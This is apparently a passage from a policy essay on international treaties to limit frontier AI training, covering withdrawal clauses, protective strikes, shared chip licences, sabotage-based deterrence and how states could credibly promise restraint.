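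The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Under Article XV, a state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the other members' supervision. They may still take protective actions against it after it leaves, so withdrawal does not free it from the ban.

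The legal basis for this is weak. Once a state has left a treaty, the treaty creates no new duties for it, so the remaining members would need another justification for attacking it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Most international lawyers accept that right only when an armed attack has happened or is about to, and a training run is hard to describe as either. The members can promise one another not to object, but that promise does not bind the state they attack.

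Article XV also gives a determined state little reason to follow the withdrawal procedure. A government that wants to leave to train larger models would lose the means to do so during the notice period. It would do better to keep its chips, announce its immediate withdrawal and dare the others to act.

### Who would act against a nuclear power?

Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for protective actions. They also admit that the penalties for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, both have them, along with a veto in the Security Council.

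Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 60. It is considering a strike on a rival's data centres that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If q is the chance that the project would otherwise end in catastrophe, the strike is worthwhile when

0.5 × 100 × q > 0.1 × 60

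which means that q must be above 12 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, so a leader who shared that view would narrowly decide against striking. The rival can also change the calculation. If it makes its threat of retaliation more convincing and raises the chance of nuclear war to 30 per cent, q must be above 36 per cent.

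The draft is more believable as a way for the United States and China to restrain other countries. Together they could deny chips to almost any third country, and few countries could retaliate. Enforcement between the two would depend on how much each feared the other's AI project compared with a war.

### Reputation and a four-month notice period

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a similar limit on compute but have no technical means of stopping each other's chips. A great power that broke the limit would then suffer little material harm, and its main reason to comply would be its reputation. Reputation would matter mostly to a state that still expected to gain from trading with the others, and Finke is not sure that a state with advanced AI would expect this.

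Reputation also does not constrain a breach that nobody sees. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, secretly expanded its own programme, and kept it going for years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered the programme sooner.

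Great powers have left treaties openly as well. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and number of large warships. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended for all its members in 1936. The others did not punish Japan for leaving, though they later built more warships. Still, the treaty had restrained battleship construction for well over a decade, which would be a long time in AI development.

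Finke would let a state leave an AI treaty at four months' notice, based on how quickly an outsider could catch up. A state outside the treaty that had been far behind might obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. The members would then want to be free of the limit by the time the data centre was ready, so that they could stay ahead. The notice period should therefore be no longer than the construction time. Finke takes the limit to be roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a site on that scale, using about a gigawatt of power, takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier data centre in about four.

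Finke's four-month notice period depends on where the limit on training runs is set. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations, an outsider with 3,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could finish a run in about ten days. It could probably install that many chips in an existing building within weeks, in which case four months would be too long. Finke also assumes that construction will not get faster and that members cannot detect an outsider acquiring chips. If members could monitor chips worldwide, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period.

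Finke's four-month notice period protects a departing member from falling behind a non-member, while Scher and colleagues' 12-month period protects the remaining members from the departing one, provided it keeps to the limits until it leaves. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Finke's treaty also has a time limit. A new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing the treaty's restrictions. If the members then could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government that wanted to be free of the restrictions could therefore wait five years and refuse to agree, without having to withdraw.

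### Keys to each other's chips

A technical lock could make it much harder for a state to leave a treaty and keep training AI. Each AI chip would need a regularly renewed digital licence and would stop working without one. If both the United States and China had to sign every licence, each could shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signature. Scher and colleagues' commentary lists this as an option for governments worried about withdrawal, along with "mutual killswitches" and moving data centres to third countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares control by several parties to "distributing a veto".

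*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how to build such a lock. A tamper-proof case would enclose the AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor the chip and enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could be given the power to set these rules. The rules might restrict where the chip can operate or require safety tests during large training runs.

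In the inequality, shared keys would make punishment nearly certain once a breach was known. As with the snapback procedure for UN sanctions on Iran, one state's refusal to continue would be enough to trigger the penalty. Shared keys would not depend on other governments to carry it out, however, because the chips would stop working.

How well this works depends on how long each licence lasts. If it lasts 30 days, a rival could stop a run of 10^26 operations at a site the size of Horinger by withholding its signature, because the run would take about 36 days. But the site could complete more than 80 runs of 10^24 operations during one 30-day licence. To prevent even one of these, licences would have to expire every few hours. Each government could then switch off the other's AI services within hours, including those that hospitals and banks rely on, and a dispute over tariffs might be enough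 to tempt one of them to do so. A lock that stopped training but let finished models run would be much safer, but it needs more sophisticated rules, which early versions may lack.

Few governments would trust a chip lock designed by a rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several solutions, including a design that both sides develop together and separate designs that check each other. It also covers overseeing chip factories and tracking the chips they produce. A state with a secret stock of unlocked chips or an unmonitored factory could get around the locks.

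The locks are also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop locks that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state. Governments would then have to replace existing chips or fit them with locks, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two years. Even then, shared keys could bind only states that had joined the treaty, and a government that expected to want freedom from it later would refuse to install the locks.

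### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that this threat will deter any state from trying. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage might begin with spies and secret cyberattacks, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, air or missile strikes on data centres.

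This idea assumes sovereign override. No state has to consent to the limit, and each enforces it because its own survival is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this has an advantage over an ordinary arms race, since both sides would slow down instead of speeding up. But the idea works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time, they can reach it, and the target will accept the damage without starting a war.

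A dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one from outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival starts 100 large runs a year and one of them is dangerous. Intelligence analysts flag 90 per cent of dangerous runs, but also 10 per cent of harmless ones. In an average year they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be right. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late. Rivals could agree in advance on what counts as dangerous, but they would then need much of the monitoring that a treaty requires.

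Sabotage must also happen before the training run ends, because the finished model fits on a single large hard drive and destroying the data centre does not affect copies stored elsewhere.

A state that expects sabotage will protect its AI project by moving it underground or cutting it off from outside networks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if large projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, ballistic attack would be the only remaining threat, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. A government may never be sure whether a computer fault that set it back a few days was an attack, but it would be under great pressure to respond to a missile strike.

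The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also flawed. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to strike only if the other attacks, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, based on a guess about what an AI system will be able to do. Leaders may well hesitate, and a rival that expects them to will not be deterred.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose controls on chips, though they do not expect these to provide perfect security. A chip could disable itself if it detected that it had crossed an unauthorised border, or it could need regular authorisation from its supplier. These measures would make smuggled chips less useful.

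### How refusal could become permanent

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. It assumes a treaty like the Scher draft, which Barnett wrote with three others. Chips could spread too widely for anyone to track. Developers could learn to train large models across many small clusters, or with much less compute. Someone could create or release a dangerous model. Governments could also become too dependent on AI, or too divided, to act.

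Barnett rates these changes by how easily governments could undo them. Refusing inspections is reversible, because a state can later agree to them. Better training methods are almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. Creating a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 or more chips to train one but only a few to run it, and nobody has a way to prove that every copy has been deleted.

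The timing of an override therefore matters. If a state refuses a treaty for five years and then joins, the treaty may no longer work. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Dividing log 100 by the log of that factor, as in the calculation of China's lag, gives the number of years until the requirement falls a hundredfold. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, using Barnett's extremes and an intermediate factor of 6.

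| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If training the model took 10^24 operations, it would fall within Scher and colleagues' limit, so the limit would have to be lowered. If it took 10^22, anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without permission, and inspectors would have to look for clusters they would be very unlikely to find.

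A treaty would probably slow this progress, since researchers often discover better methods by running large experiments. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that about 5,000 technical researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and check where they work. But a small team with ordinary computers can do some of this research, and a state could hide it in a military laboratory. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will achieve little.

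Barnett admits that nobody can say in advance when it will be too late, and so wants governments to act early. They could track chips, keep chipmaking in a few places and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. They could also develop monitoring technology and exchange information about their AI programmes. None of this would require a state to stop developing AI, so the cost of compliance (C) would be low. States could keep the option of a stricter treaty without agreeing now on whether they will need one.

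### If governments come to fear the technology

The best reply to Khodjaev's thesis is that a government that comes to fear superintelligence will restrain its own companies without outside pressure. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to stop their own projects would probably also try to stop other people's. Fear would thus raise the chance of punishment (p) and lower C.

The Cold War offers some support. Finke recalls that President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. States that feared such a war later accepted kinds of international inspection they had never allowed before. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union also opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. Fear led both to limit their nuclear weapons, but each kept what it thought it needed to survive. A halt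 to superintelligence would leave no such reserve, although both sides could keep the AI they already had.

A treaty would also require governments to fear the same thing. A leader who fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop everyone from building it, but one who mainly fears that a rival will get it first has a reason to hurry, and every warning about the power of AI strengthens that reason.

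The states would also need to be about equally afraid of catastrophe. Suppose a state expects to gain 100 from building superintelligence and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. It will stop if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. If one state puts the chance at 20 per cent and its rival puts it at 5, the first will stop and the rival will carry on. The first state could offer its rival a larger reward for stopping, share its evidence or threaten force. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the threat of force faces the same difficulty as protective actions.

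So far, American and Chinese leaders have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which they could do without fearing AI very much. A serious accident might change their minds quickly, but by then better training methods might have made a limit on compute unworkable.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

Even a frightened state may refuse to stop developing AI if it thinks a rival will use the pause to get ahead and then dominate it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not destroy or subjugate them if AI made it far more powerful. They focus on how a state would use its power and do not assume that it stops developing AI. They doubt that AI will make any state so dominant, but warn that an adversary who expected this might start a war to prevent it.

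Such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made enormously rich and strong. Leaders also get replaced, or change their minds once they have the power to do as they like. Patell and Guest show that spending money now to prove good intentions does not help, because an aggressive state would spend it too. It would gain even more than a peaceful state from being left alone until it was ready.

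In Patell and Guest's simplest model, a penalty can keep a state to its promise not to dominate others only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If domination were worth 500 to a state and the damage to its reputation only 50, the promise would be worthless. They therefore consider stronger arrangements. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if it broke its word. Weapons could have built-in locks that prevented a first strike. A detected attack could automatically disable some of the attacker's own data centres. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today, and a sufficiently powerful state might take its chips back by force.

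They are more hopeful when the adversary is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival counts its own subjugation as a loss of 1,000 and a preventive war as a loss of 200. It will start the war if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 20 per cent. It puts the chance that AI can make a state dominant at 60 per cent, the chance that the United States will achieve this first at 70 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then abuse its power at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American promises reassure it only partly, lowering the last figure from 60 to 45 per cent, the result falls to about 19 per cent and it does not attack.

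A government deciding whether to stop AI training under a treaty needs enough confidence in its rival's compliance to make stopping the better choice, but not proof that the rival will never cheat.
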